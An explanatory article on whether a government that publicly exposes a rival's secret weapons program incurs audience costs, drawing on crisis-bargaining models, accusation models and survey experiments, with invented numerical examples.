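# Audience costs for a government that publicly exposes a rival's secret program

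## What audience costs are, and how exposure might create them

A government that discovers a rival's secret program, such as a hidden missile factory or an undeclared enrichment plant, has four broad options. It can stay silent and keep watching. It can warn the rival in private. It can expose the program, which means revealing it officially and publicly rather than letting it leak. Or it can expose the program and add a red line, a public statement that it will respond if the rival takes a specified action. Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos (2021), in *Private Eyes in the Sky*, call the choice of whether, when and how to release such information the "disclosure decision".

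Exposing a secret program puts pressure on the government or armed group that runs it (the target), and may also put pressure on the government that exposes it (the discloser). Once the discloser has told its voters that a dangerous program exists, they may expect it to do something. If the target then continues the program, the discloser has to act or back down publicly. The theory of audience costs in international relations deals with leaders who back down in public, but scholars developed it for leaders who had made threats. Whether it also applies to a government that has revealed a secret without making a threat is a separate question.

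### Threats and what makes them believable

An audience cost is the additional political damage a leader suffers for breaking a public commitment, compared with never having made it. Suppose one president vows to defend an island and lets it fall, while another lets it fall without having said anything. Both lose support, and the audience cost is the extra support the first one loses. The term comes from *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994), which models a crisis as a contest of endurance in which the audience cost of backing down grows the longer the public confrontation lasts.

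Audience costs matter because threats are easy to make and therefore easy to doubt. Coercion is the use of threats, or of limited force, to change what another party chooses to do. Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, stresses that the other side still decides the outcome. Coercion takes two forms. Deterrence aims to keep an act from starting, as when a state promises war if foreign troops cross its border. Compellence aims to make the other side do something or stop something already under way, as when a navy blockades a port until the country behind it withdraws its missiles. The economist Thomas Schelling coined the term "compellence", and both he and Biddle regard it as harder than deterrence. Biddle cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who reviewed five empirical studies and concluded that compellence works only about 35 percent of the time.

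A secret program is already running when a government exposes it, so if that government wants the program ended, it is trying to compel its rival, however it describes its goal. It can still hope to deter the next step, such as a first test, but that is a more modest aim.

A leader can make a threat believable by tying their hands, which means making it costly to back down later. A prime minister does this by telling parliament that an attack on an ally means war. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) contrasts tying hands with sinking costs, where the leader pays up front, for example by mobilizing troops. The money is gone whether or not the leader follows through, so spending it shows seriousness but doesn't make backing down more costly. A leader who ties their hands loses nothing if the threat works, but loses a great deal if it fails and they back down.

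The danger is lock-in, the point at which backing down would hurt a government more than fighting or escalating. For example, a leader is locked in if they expect to lose office for retreating but only a little popularity for ordering a limited air strike. Fearon accepted that tying hands raises the risk of war in this way, but still thought leaders should generally prefer it to sinking costs. Reiter (2025) quotes and disputes this view in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, and the disagreement bears directly on exposure.

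### Domestic and foreign audiences

The people who can punish a leader at home are voters, legislators and rival politicians or, in an autocracy, the generals and party colleagues who could remove the leader. Abroad, they are allies and other rivals. Voters may dislike incompetence or humiliation, while an ally wants to know whether the promises it relies on will be kept. Schelling had this foreign audience in mind when he wrote in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, that the cost of abandoning a commitment was "the discrediting of other commitments".

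Foreign audiences also react to the revelation itself, whatever the discloser does next. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson describe two ways that publicizing a violation of international rules can lead to more violations. States that learn how common cheating is may conclude that cheating would bring them little disgrace. States that learn of a nearby program may also feel threatened enough to start their own. Carnegie and Carson argue that a well-informed government will therefore tend to hide a rival's violation when it sees little chance of reversing it, and publicize it otherwise.

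A neighbor that begins arming after an exposure is protecting itself, not punishing the discloser for breaking its word, so its response is not an audience cost in the strict sense. It still makes a failed exposure worse for the discloser, which then faces the original program and possibly the neighbor's as well.

### The commitment claim

The commitment claim holds that exposure obliges the discloser to act if the target carries on, even when no threat was stated. It has five links:

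1. Exposure shows the public that the government knows about the program, so the government can no longer plead ignorance.
2. The public expects a response.
3. If none comes, the public punishes the leader.
4. Both governments can see this coming. Either the discloser acts in order to escape punishment, or the target, expecting it to act, yields first.
5. The target has an audience of its own, and may be unable to yield in public even if it would like to.

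The political scientist Austin Carson makes a similar argument about covert intervention in wars. In the interview *Austin Carson* (E-International Relations, 2019), he said that rivals who expose one another surrender control of a conflict "by inviting domestic constraints", and that staying quiet reduces those constraints. His book *Secret Wars* (2018) uses this reasoning to explain why enemies sometimes help each other keep secrets. He limits the theory to wars that both sides want to contain, and says in the interview that governments often keep peacetime covert action secret for other reasons. Extending the theory to a peacetime weapons program is plausible but would need its own evidence.

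The claim that exposure creates audience costs depends on what the public learns, because the target may learn very little. Carson compares limited war to a theater in which the adversary can see backstage and the domestic audience usually cannot. On this view, exposure mainly informs voters. But if voters have heard rumors for years, it is less obvious what an official statement adds. Reiter raises this puzzle in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), asking why the "fig leaf of public denial" should matter so much when everybody knows what is going on. One possible answer is that official confirmation makes the government answerable for the problem in a way that a newspaper story does not.

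There is better evidence that leaders worry about exposure creating an expectation of a response than that it reliably does so. Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos draw on earlier research showing that leaders use secrecy partly to escape political pressure to act when they would rather not. Their Good Authority article, *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program*, suggests that Washington may have kept quiet about Chinese missile silos for this reason, but also offers the protection of intelligence sources as an explanation. It adds that satellite images can mobilize the public against confrontation as well as for it, since a frightened public might want negotiations. Lin-Greenberg's lecture slides, *Information Disclosure*, hypothesize that support for more assertive policies rises when commercial satellite firms and similar groups reveal activity that no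 government has acknowledged.

*Accountability of Politicians in International Crises and the Nature of Audience Cost* presents a formal model in which citizens have no intrinsic preference for leaders who keep their word, yet their best strategy is always to punish leaders who initiate a crisis and then back down. Whether they punish backing down more than going to war depends on the status quo and on how costly the war would be. The model's result applies to exposure only if exposing the program initiates a crisis. A government that shows photographs on television and calls the program intolerable has arguably done so. If it includes the same facts in an annual threat assessment, it probably has not, and the result would then give no reason to expect voters to punish inaction.

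If the public would punish the discloser for backing down, a target that recognizes this in time, and believes it, has a reason to stop its program. Exposure then works as leverage. A target that doesn't recognize the threat of punishment, or thinks the discloser will accept the embarrassment, carries on and leaves the discloser to bear the audience cost. Evidence that the cost exists is therefore not enough for a government to decide whether to expose a program.

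Exposure can also make it harder for the target to back down in front of its own public. A ruler who might shelve a program after a private warning may be unable to do so soon after a foreign government has denounced it, because that would look like surrender. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) credits the political scientist Shuhei Kurizaki with the finding that states make threats in private to avoid arousing the public in the threatened state. John Schuessler, reviewing Carson's book in the H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, notes that domestic hawks can endanger efforts to control escalation in democratic and non-democratic states alike. If both governments face such audiences, exposure can make it harder for either to back down.

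### How exposure differs from a private warning and a red line

The four options differ in who learns what, and in what the discloser has promised.

| Option | What the discloser's public learns | What the target learns | What the discloser has promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing | Nothing, unless it detects the spying | Nothing |
| Private warning | Nothing | That the discloser knows, and perhaps what it might do | Something to the target at most |
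| Exposure | That the program exists | That the discloser knows and has told everyone | Nothing explicit |
| Exposure with a red line | That the program exists, and which act will bring a response | Which act to avoid | A response to that act |

A private warning can be specific, and it lets both governments back down out of public view. But the government giving it risks little at home by bluffing, so the target has less reason to believe the warning.

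A red line commits a government because outsiders can check whether the government enforces it. Altman and Miller (2017), in *Red lines in nuclear nonproliferation*, describe red lines as limits on nuclear capabilities that a state cannot exceed without risking a punitive response. Their examples include enriching uranium, building a weapon and conducting a nuclear test. When a state crosses a red line by conducting a test, voters and allies know that a response is due, and if none follows, they know that the government has not kept its commitment.

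A government that only exposes a program has named no forbidden act, no deadline and no penalty. By Schelling's standards, this is poor compellence. He held that without a deadline, a demand for action is "only a posture, or a ceremony with no consequences". He also observed that "Go back" invites the question "How far?" A demand to end a program is similarly unclear about whether the target must pause the work, dismantle the equipment or let inspectors in. A threat also needs a credible assurance that compliance will bring relief, and exposure alone does not provide one.

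The demand's vagueness weakens it but also gives the disclosing government a way out. With no deadline after which waiting would count as backing down, a leader can go on "monitoring the situation" for years. But Schelling doubted that governments escape so easily, writing that even "commitments not deliberately incurred" cannot be "undone cheaply". If he was right, a government can acquire an obligation through what others reasonably took it to mean.

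Exposure can therefore bind a leader to varying degrees, measured here by the carry-over share, s, the fraction of an explicit threat's audience cost that exposure alone creates. In an invented example, a leader who breaks an explicit threat loses 20 more points of approval than one who never spoke, and a leader who exposes a program and then does nothing loses 5 more points than one who stayed silent. Then s is 5/20, or 0.25. If s is close to 1, exposure binds a leader about as tightly as a threat does, and if it is 0, the commitment claim fails at its third link.

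### The case that exposure promises nothing

Many governments may expose programs because doing so commits them to little. On this view, exposure is itself a response, and an easy one. It embarrasses the target, alerts the target's enemies and perhaps forces the target to move equipment or change suppliers. People who wanted the government to act can see that it has.

Research on coercive disclosure, the release of intelligence to make a rival change its behavior, gives this view some support. Riemer and Sobelman (2019), in *Coercive Disclosure*, describe Israel's growing reliance on the practice. A later article, *Coercive disclosure* (2023), argues that published intelligence can limit an adversary's options, force it to adjust its plans and rally audiences at home and abroad. Much of the harm to the target comes from the publication itself, so the discloser need not promise anything further.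 The article also acknowledges that a target may not give way if it is determined or can withstand public pressure.

Reiter similarly argues that states, leaders and societies dislike tying their hands, because a government that cannot back out may end up in the wrong war. He expects them to do it only in narrow circumstances and as loosely as they can, and to be more inclined to sink costs. Exposing a secret program arguably fits that preference. It can compromise an intelligence source, and the government bears that loss immediately, whatever the target does. Exposure may therefore convey seriousness, as mobilizing troops does, while leaving the government free to do nothing more.

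But this is mainly an argument about what leaders intend, while the commitment claim is about what audiences infer. A leader may choose exposure because it seems to commit the government to little, and still find that voters heard a promise, as the Carter administration did after it publicly confirmed a Soviet brigade in Cuba in 1979 and then had to retreat. Reiter's thesis also suggests why such cases could be rare even if exposure is risky. Cautious governments would expose programs mostly when they expected to get away with inaction, so the record would make exposure look safer than it is.

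Not every cost to a government that discloses a rival's secrets is evidence that exposure creates audience costs. Riemer and Podeh (2026), in *The effectiveness of coercive intelligence disclosure*, find that disclosure campaigns can backfire by imposing political or diplomatic costs on the state that runs them. One such cost would be a quarrel with a friendly government whose citizens appear in the revelations, but that quarrel would not result from a failure to follow through.

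Voters may turn on a leader after an exposure because the leader seemed to promise action, or because they now know about a dangerous program that nobody has stopped. Only the first reaction is an audience cost as defined above. Comparing a leak with an official announcement offers a way to tell the two apart. A leader who does nothing should suffer more after the announcement if voters object to the broken promise, but about equally in both cases if they object to the unchecked program.

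## What bargaining models say about a government that exposes a rival

If exposing a program binds a leader even partly, it matters whether being bound is an advantage. Bargaining models help answer this because they specify each side's choices and losses, which makes it possible to derive what each government would do if it expected the other to act in its own interest. The best-known models describe crises in which two governments have already made public demands of each other, so applying them to exposure requires extra assumptions. Some conclusions depend heavily on those assumptions.

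### Fearon's war of attrition

The contest of endurance in the 1994 model by Fearon is a war of attrition over a prize, such as a piece of territory, that two governments both want. At every moment each leader has three choices:

- Attack. The crisis ends in war, and each side bears its own cost of fighting.
- Back down. The rival takes the prize, and the leader who gave way pays an audience cost.
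- Escalate, which here means holding firm while the public confrontation continues. Nobody pays yet, but backing down later becomes more expensive for both leaders.

Özyurt (2014), in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, restates the game with audience costs that grow linearly, so a leader who backs down at time t incurs a cost of c × t. The rate c is high for a leader with an attentive public that can punish failure. The leader prefers backing down until lock-in at t = w/c, when the audience cost equals the cost of war, w, and prefers war after that.

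Suppose that war would cost each side 12. One government is a democracy whose audience cost grows by 3 a week, and the other is an autocracy whose audience cost grows by 1 a week. The democracy reaches lock-in after 4 weeks and the autocracy after 12. If both leaders know these figures, the autocratic leader gives way at once, because he can see that the democracy will fight rather than retreat from week 4 and that holding out until then would only increase his own audience cost. The democratic leader wins the prize without fighting or incurring an audience cost, because her public would have punished her for retreating.

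Real leaders don't know exactly what war would cost a rival. In Fearon's full model, each leader knows their own side's cost but has only a rough idea of the other's. Suppose the crisis can last at most four weeks and each side's cost of war is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 24. By week 4 the democracy's audience cost is 12, so there is a one-in-two chance that its leader would rather fight than back down. The autocracy's audience cost is only 4, so the chance for its leader is one in six. The autocracy therefore faces the opponent more likely to prefer fighting, and is itself more likely to back down. Fearon found that who backs down depends on this comparison of audience costs, and that the military strength and interests both sides can observe have no direct effect once the crisis has begun.

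Exposure fits the game imperfectly. Audience costs start to grow when a dispute becomes public, so exposing a program could plausibly trigger them. But leaders in the game cannot wait forever, which Özyurt makes explicit by assuming that endless escalation is worse than war for both sides. A government that has exposed a program without setting a deadline can often wait indefinitely. If voters put up with the delay, c, the rate at which audience costs grow, is tiny. At 0.1 a week instead of 3, the democracy in the example would reach lock-in after 120 weeks rather than 4.

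The game also differs in its prize, which neither side enjoys until the other gives way. A target already has its program and may be finishing it while the two governments wait. Delay then favors the target, even if the discloser is becoming more willing to fight.

### When a stronger audience is a handicap

Özyurt changed one feature of Fearon's game and found that a demanding public can be a handicap in a crisis, whereas Fearon's result suggests it is always an asset. In Fearon's version, leaders hold out to the end only if war would harm them relatively little. Özyurt adds leaders who will never back down, however much harm war would do them, for example because they are convinced that powerful groups at home would not accept a retreat. Each government thinks there is some chance, z, that the other's leader is this stubborn. Flexible leaders can bluff by imitating stubborn ones, and they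 become more convincing the longer they hold out.

A flexible leader keeps waiting only if the chance that the rival is about to give way makes up for the extra audience cost of waiting. Leaders whose costs rise quickly need a bigger chance. In equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, the leader's rival must therefore give way at the rate c/(v + ct), where c is the rate at which the leader's audience costs rise, v is the value of the prize, and t is the time elapsed. Because a democracy's costs grow faster than an autocrat's, a flexible autocrat facing a democracy gives way at a higher rate than the democracy does. As a result, an autocrat who holds out will soon gain a reputation for stubbornness.

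Which effect is stronger depends on whether the democracy reaches lock-in before the autocrat has convinced it that he is stubborn. Özyurt shows that the democracy has the advantage only if v/w, the value of the prize divided by the cost of war, is greater than z/(1 − z). If the prize is worth 6 and war costs 12, v/w is 0.5, so z must be below one third. If z is 0.2, the autocrat gives way at the start 40 percent of the time. If z is 0.4, the autocrat has the advantage, and the democracy sometimes gives way at the start.

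Özyurt offers this as a reason leaders use public threats selectively. President George H. W. Bush explicitly threatened Saddam Hussein over Kuwait in 1990, but he and President Clinton both kept their policy on Bosnia vague. Britain was mild with Iran in the Abadan crisis of 1951 and stern with Argentina over the Falklands in 1982. These cases illustrate the formula but do not test it, since nobody has measured v, w or z for any of them.

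The handicap seems likely to appear in disputes over secret programs. A government that has hidden and paid for a program for years, at some risk of discovery, may well be stubborn, so z is probably high. The discloser may want the program gone, but not nearly enough to justify a war, so v/w may be low.

Özyurt also separates the level of an audience cost from the speed at which it grows. If two states' audience costs grow at the same speed, the state that starts from a higher level always has the advantage, whereas faster growth can backfire. A red line creates a high audience cost immediately because the government has made a definite promise that it could break. Exposure without a red line probably creates a low cost at first, which grows as reporters keep asking what the government will do. If so, exposure gives the government leverage mainly through growth, which is less dependable than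 a high starting level.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

In the war of attrition model, audience costs build up automatically. In Fearon's 1997 model of tying hands and sinking costs, leaders choose whether to create them. Leaders in that model never bluff, meaning that they never create audience costs or sink costs and then fail to respond when challenged. Fearon noted that this result is puzzling because some real leaders do bluff.

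Slantchev's lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014), use a numerical example to show how the two methods differ. A challenger decides whether to start a crisis with a defender. The challenger gets 0 from the status quo, 10 from winning without a fight and −10 from backing down. In a war with a weak defender, a tough challenger gets −1 and a weak challenger gets −12. The weak challenger would therefore back down if the defender resisted, so its threats are not believable.

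Sinking costs can separate the two kinds of challenger. Suppose that mobilizing troops lowers the tough challenger's payoff by 5 and the weak one's by 11. Even if the defender surrendered, the weak challenger would end up with 10 − 11 = −1, which is worse than doing nothing. Only tough challengers mobilize, so the defender can believe them. Tying hands can make even a weak challenger prefer war to backing down. If he makes a public promise and breaking it would lower his payoff by 6, backing down yields −16 and war yields −12. A weak defender would get −10 from giving way and −12 or worse from fighting, so she gives way whichever kind of challenger she faces.

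The method fails against a tough defender, who gets −5 or better from fighting and so resists. Suppose the challenger thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the defender is weak. For a weak challenger, tying his hands is then worth (2/3 × 10) − (1/3 × 15), or about 1.7, which is better than the status quo. He takes the gamble, and one time in three he ends up in a war he would much rather have avoided. Slantchev calls this "war with regret" and argues that it need not involve any mistake, because a reasonable gamble can turn out badly.

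If exposure tied hands completely, Fearon's result would imply that governments expose programs only when they are prepared to act. A government that exposed a program and did nothing when it continued would then have either misjudged the situation or not been bound very tightly by the exposure. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) offers another possibility. It models mobilization as both sinking costs and tying hands, since troops cost money and improve the odds of winning, and finds that bluffing can then occur in equilibrium. Exposure may also do both, because it can sacrifice an intelligence source and raise expectations at home.

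As a sunk cost, however, exposure is a doubtful signal. The mobilization in the lecture notes is a clear signal because it is much more expensive for the weak challenger. Losing a source does not obviously hurt a weak government more. A government preparing an air strike needs the source to find its targets, so the loss may hurt it more than a government that never meant to act. A rival could reasonably conclude from a detailed public briefing that no attack is coming.

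### A worked example

The following example uses invented figures to apply the models to the carry-over share, s. Suppose that a halt to the rival's program counts as 0. The program will cost the discloser 10 if nobody stops it, and stopping it by force would cost 14 in all. A leader who made an explicit threat and then backed down would lose 8 on top of the harm from the program.

A government that stays silent gets −10. It does not attack, because force would leave it worse off than tolerating the program. After an exposure that fails, the discloser can use force and get −14, or do nothing and get −10 − 8s. It still does nothing at s = 0.25, which yields −12, but uses force at s = 0.75, where doing nothing would yield −16. Lock-in begins at s = 0.5, where the two options yield the same payoff.

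Exposure is worth trying only if the probability p that the target halts is high enough. With s = 0.25, a failed exposure brings a loss of 12, so exposure beats silence if 12 × (1 − p) is less than 10, which requires p to be above 1/6. With s = 0.75, the loss is 14 and p has to be above 2/7.

| Carry-over share (s) | Result of backing down | What the discloser does if the target carries on | Chance of a halt needed to beat silence |
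|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | Backs down | Anything above 0 |
| 0.25 | −12 | Backs down | More than 1/6 (17%) |
| 0.5 | −14 | Could do either | More than 2/7 (29%) |
| 0.75 | −16 | Uses force | More than 2/7 (29%) |
| 1 (same as an explicit threat) | −18 | Uses force | More than 2/7 (29%) |

The required chance stops rising at s = 0.5 because a locked-in government avoids the audience cost by fighting. Since the leader doesn't back down, voters never punish the leader for it, and the audience cost would affect the decision to use force without showing up in polls or election results.

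But p depends partly on what the target expects the discloser to do. If s is 0.25 and the target knows it, the target can see that the discloser won't attack. It may still halt because of embarrassment, the loss of foreign suppliers or sanctions from other governments, but not out of fear of the discloser. If s is 0.75 and the target knows it, the target has to take into account that the discloser will certainly attack if the program continues.

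The discloser gains leverage when retreat becomes worse for it than force, but it then loses the freedom to retreat. It can make its threat believable while privately keeping the option to walk away only if the target misjudges s. A target that overestimates s may give way to a government that would have done nothing, while one that underestimates s carries on and provokes an attack it did not expect. Underestimates are a concern because, according to Slantchev's lecture notes, an autocrat used to a different political system may not believe that voters can constrain a democratic leader, even when they do. This risk exists with explicit threats, and is presumably greater when the discloser has made no threat and the target has to guess how voters understood the disclosure.

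A leader may expose a program because doing so seems to commit the government to little, then become locked in as audience costs grow. Suppose that s is 0.25 on the day of the announcement and rises by 0.05 a month as legislators hold hearings and the press keeps returning to the subject. The discloser reaches lock-in after five months. This result depends on Fearon's assumption that costs grow with time. If public attention fades instead, s falls and the leader becomes freer to back down.

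Nothing in the example determines s. Slantchev (2006), in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, points out that most studies assume audience costs without explaining where they come from. In his model, citizens punish leaders for policies that citizens would have rejected if they had known as much as the leaders did. Citizens learn about the quality of a policy from politicians, who may have reasons to mislead them, and from the media, which may be inaccurate or biased. Exposure could therefore hurt a leader even if nobody heard a promise, because it gives voters the information they need to judge the government's inaction. That part of the loss would not count toward s.

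### The target's retreat and the case for private threats

The models discussed so far give the target no extra penalty for giving way in public. In *Efficient Secrecy*, Kurizaki (2007) models a crisis in which both the government making a threat and the government receiving it have domestic audiences. He finds that a private threat of limited credibility can be as compelling as a fully credible public one, because the protection secrecy gives a leader who yields can make up for the threat's lower credibility.

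Suppose the target values its program at 9. It would lose 12 if attacked, counting the damage to the program. If it retreated in public, it would lose 5 in addition to the program. The discloser warns it privately, and the target thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the discloser will attack if it carries on. Its expected loss from carrying on is 0.8 × 12, or 9.6. It would lose 9 by halting quietly, so it halts.

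Now suppose the discloser makes the same demand in public and commits itself so firmly that it is certain to attack if the target carries on. The target then loses 12 by carrying on and 14 by halting, 9 from giving up the program and 5 from the public humiliation. It carries on, even though the threat has gone from 80 percent credible to completely credible. No public threat could make this target halt, because a threat can't be more credible than this one. The same threat would work if the target lost less than 3 from retreating in public.

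With s = 0.75, exposing this target's program is the worst thing the discloser can do. The target carries on and the discloser uses force, which leaves the discloser at −14, compared with −10 for saying nothing and 0 for a successful private warning. The target is also worse off, because it loses 12 from the attack and would have lost 9 from a quiet halt. Both governments can foresee this outcome, but neither can avoid it once the program is public. If the discloser does not know whether the target's audience cost for a public retreat is 5 or only 2, exposure becomes a gamble like the one in Slantchev's notes, and it beats silence if the probability of the lower figure is above 2/7.

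In this example, the discloser would lose 14 by attacking and 10 by dropping the matter, so a target that knew those figures would ignore any private warning that left the discloser free to back down. The 80 percent therefore has to come from the target's uncertainty. The target may suspect that the discloser would lose little by attacking, or that it fears the program much more than it has let on. Private warnings should therefore work best for governments whose intentions are hard to read or that have used force before. A government that everyone knows is reluctant to use force should find them least effective, and it is also the most tempted to go public.

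Kurizaki illustrates his argument with the dispute between the United States and Britain over Alaska's border with Canada. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2018) provides a different kind of support, using machine learning to analyze more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963. Private Soviet statements affected the White House's view of Soviet resolve more than public ones did, and actions affected it more than either. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that private statements don't matter because a government risks little by making them. But the study covers a democracy interpreting an autocracy's signals, while the target of exposure will often be an autocracy interpreting a democracy's.

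A government that warns a rival privately can still expose the secret program if the warning fails. After an exposure, the rival can no longer halt the program without its own public knowing what it gave up. This favors warning first, unless the rival would use the extra time to hide the equipment or finish the work.

### What models of accusation add

Two models deal directly with the decision to name a wrongdoer. In the model by Carnegie and Carson, the main danger of exposure comes from third states. A powerful enforcer, such as the United States, watches a state that may be building nuclear weapons. A neighboring state cannot see whether it is. The game runs as follows:

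1. The suspected state, which may have a strong or a weak need for the weapons, decides whether to break the rules.
2. The enforcer observes what it did and knows how severely it can punish it.
3. If there is a violation, the enforcer either publicizes it or conceals it.
4. If the enforcer publicizes it, the violator can give up its program, or keep it and take the punishment.
5. The neighbor decides whether to start a program of its own.

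The enforcer wants as many states as possible to obey the rules, and it slightly prefers not to conceal evidence. In an example with invented numbers, each obedient state adds 10 to the enforcer's payoff and concealment subtracts 1. If the enforcer publicizes the violation and the violator gives up, both states obey and the enforcer gets 20. If the violator persists and the neighbor copies it, the enforcer gets 0. If the enforcer conceals the violation and the neighbor keeps obeying, it gets 9. The enforcer therefore keeps quiet when it knows that the violator will persist and that the neighbor would copy it if the violation became public.

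An enforcer has reason to conceal a violation only if the neighbor would follow the violator's example. If the neighbor would build weapons in any event, or would never build them, the enforcer loses nothing by publicizing the violation and avoids the effort of hiding it. The neighbor must also be uncertain about other states' interests. When Carnegie and Carson solve the game with every state fully informed about the others' interests, the enforcer never conceals a violation, because the neighbor can work out that one has occurred without being told. Even when the neighbor is uncertain, silence reassures it only if it thinks a hidden violation is fairly unlikely.

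The model contains no audience cost for the enforcer. An enforcer that publicizes a violation and fails to stop it is harmed only by the neighbor's reaction. If the violator persists, punishment follows automatically and the enforcer loses nothing by it, so there is no question of whether the enforcer will follow through. In effect, Carnegie and Carson set s at 0 and still find good reasons for silence. A government could therefore reject the commitment claim entirely and still be right to keep a rival's program secret.

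Their mechanism can also produce lock-in in the worked example. With s = 0.25, doing nothing after a failed exposure yielded −12, and the discloser did not act. If a frightened neighbor then starts arming and this lowers the discloser's payoff by another 6, doing nothing yields −18. Force, at −14, is now the better choice if destroying the original program would also calm the neighbor. Any reaction that lowered the payoff by more than 2 would have been enough. The discloser is locked in mainly by events abroad, so a study of its voters would not explain why it fought.

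The other model starts from a victim that has already suffered harm. In *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017) ask when a victim should publicly blame its attacker. An attacker is vulnerable if blame would hurt it, and the victim may or may not know whether its attacker is vulnerable. Blaming a vulnerable attacker brings the victim a gain, g. Blaming an invulnerable one brings a loss, c for a victim that knows the facts and C for one that does not. Silence also brings a loss, N for a victim that knows the facts and n for one that does not. They assume that N is at least as large as n, because the public is angrier with a government that knows who did it and stays silent.

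A victim that knows whether the attacker is vulnerable always blames a vulnerable one, and blames an invulnerable one only if its loss from staying silent (N) is greater than its loss from blaming (c). A victim that does not know should blame if it thinks the chance that the attacker is vulnerable is above (C − n)/(g + C), where C is its loss from blaming an invulnerable attacker, n is its loss from staying silent, and g is its gain from blaming a vulnerable one. With C = 8, n = 2 and g = 4, that threshold is 6/12, or 50 percent. If public anger raises n to 5, the threshold falls to 25 percent. If n exceeds C, the victim should accuse even an attacker it is almost sure it cannot hurt.

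Edwards and colleagues use this to explain why some governments stay silent. When China stopped exporting rare earths to Japan to make it release a detained fishing captain, Japan did not accuse China directly. It had no good way to punish China, and they argue that blame without punishment "only makes the victim look weak". The United States, by contrast, publicly blamed Russia for the theft of emails from the Democratic National Committee in 2016, although President Obama later said he doubted that public shaming would work on the Russian government. Edwards and colleagues attribute the accusation to mounting public pressure, which in their terms means that N had grown larger than c.

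This reverses part of the commitment claim, because the public already expects action and an accusation helps to satisfy that expectation. In the worked example, if a newspaper has already revealed the program, public anger at official silence might lower the government's payoff from silence by 3, from −10 to −13. If an official accusation removes that anger, then with s = 0.25 it yields −12 at worst, so it beats silence even if the target is certain to carry on. With s = 0.75, the worst result is −14, and accusation beats silence if the chance of a halt is above 1/14. A government that faces an outcry may therefore have good reason to accuse a rival even when it has little hope of stopping the program.

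The blame model ends with the accusation, so the attacker cannot respond by backing down or standing firm. The attacker also has no public of its own to worry about. Edwards and colleagues use a single cost of failed blame to cover several things, including an ultimatum that the victim does not carry out, the embarrassment of looking powerless and retaliation by the attacker. An accusation, unlike an ultimatum, may not contain a promise, but the model treats the two as the same move with the same cost. The model can therefore show when public anger makes an accusation worthwhile, but it does not estimate how much of the cost of a broken threat a government would bear for an accusation alone.

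## Survey experiments on leaders who speak and then do not act

Bargaining models show what a government would do at each value of s, the share of a broken threat's audience cost that exposure alone creates, but they cannot supply the value, which depends on how voters react. Researchers test such reactions by giving people different versions of a story about a leader and asking whether they approve of what the leader did. These stories can include broken threats of any kind. Records of real crises are a poorer guide because leaders tend to avoid threats that voters would punish them for abandoning, so the largest audience costs seldom appear.

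### The penalty for a broken threat

Most later experiments copy the design in Tomz (2007), *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*. Respondents read that one country has invaded its neighbor. Some then read that the US president said the United States would stay out, and it did. Others read that the president threatened to use force against the invader but never did. The United States stays out in both stories, so a gap in approval between the groups must come from the threat. Tomz also varied the invader's form of government, motives and strength, and the American interests at stake, so that the result would not depend on one crisis.

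A verbal threat followed by inaction lowered approval of the president by 16 percentage points. The penalty was larger when the president had gone beyond words, for example with a show of force. It appeared throughout the population and was especially large among politically active citizens, who have the most influence on policy.

Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, point out that this design is ambiguous because the president in the comparison group publicly says the country will stay out, instead of saying nothing. A government that finds a rival's secret program usually chooses between exposure and silence, and voters may not treat silence like an announced decision to stay out. The 16 points are therefore only an approximate measure of the audience cost of a threat compared with saying nothing.

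Levy and colleagues wanted to know whether voters dislike inconsistency in general or only failures to carry out threats to fight. In the summer of 2014, they gave each of 2,226 Americans one of six stories. In some, the president threatened to send troops and didn't. In others, the president promised to stay out and then sent troops.

| What the president said | What the president did | Reason given for the change | Approval |
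|---|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | No change | 51% |
| Would send troops | Stayed out | None | 29% |
| Would send troops | Stayed out | New information | 65% |
| Would send troops | Sent troops | No change | 53% |
| Would stay out | Sent troops | None | 41% |
| Would stay out | Sent troops | New information | 51% |

The president lost 22 points for backing out of a threat and 12 for entering a conflict after promising to stay out. One explanation Levy and colleagues suggest is that a threat specifies the act that will trigger a response, so voters can easily tell when the president has failed to keep it. A promise to stay out has no such trigger, and people may think it applies only for now. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, it counts against the commitment claim, because a government that only exposes a program has not specified a trigger either.

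The penalty for the broken threat disappeared when the president explained that new information showed intervention was not in the country's interest and that military experts agreed. Approval was 14 points higher than for a president who had stayed out from the start. In a follow-up survey, new intelligence and expert agreement each reduced the penalty for inconsistency on their own, intelligence by slightly more.

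A government that exposes a secret program should find it easy to excuse later inaction by saying that new intelligence shows the work has slowed. Voters would struggle to check this claim because most of what they know about the program came from the government's own intelligence. The excuse would be less convincing if opposition legislators had seen the same intelligence and disagreed, but the survey's hypothetical president faced no such critics.

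The table also bears on lock-in, because a president who had made a threat got 53 percent approval for sending troops and only 29 percent for backing out. But the scenario ended before respondents learned whether the troops won or how many died. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that Tomz's study showed that audience costs exist but did not compare them with the political cost of going to war. They therefore measured presidential approval for every crisis outcome, including war.

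### What voters are punishing

Approval may fall after a broken threat partly because voters disliked the threat itself. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, argue that voters can punish a leader both for being inconsistent and for threatening force in the first place. They call the second penalty a belligerence cost.

Suppose that 50 percent of voters approve of a president who stays out and 30 percent approve of one who threatens and then retreats. Of the 20-point difference, 8 points might come from voters who disliked the threat itself and 12 from voters who objected to the retreat. The standard comparison measures only the total. Only the 12 points give the president a reason not to retreat, because the other 8 are lost whether the president fights or retreats, like money spent on mobilizing troops.

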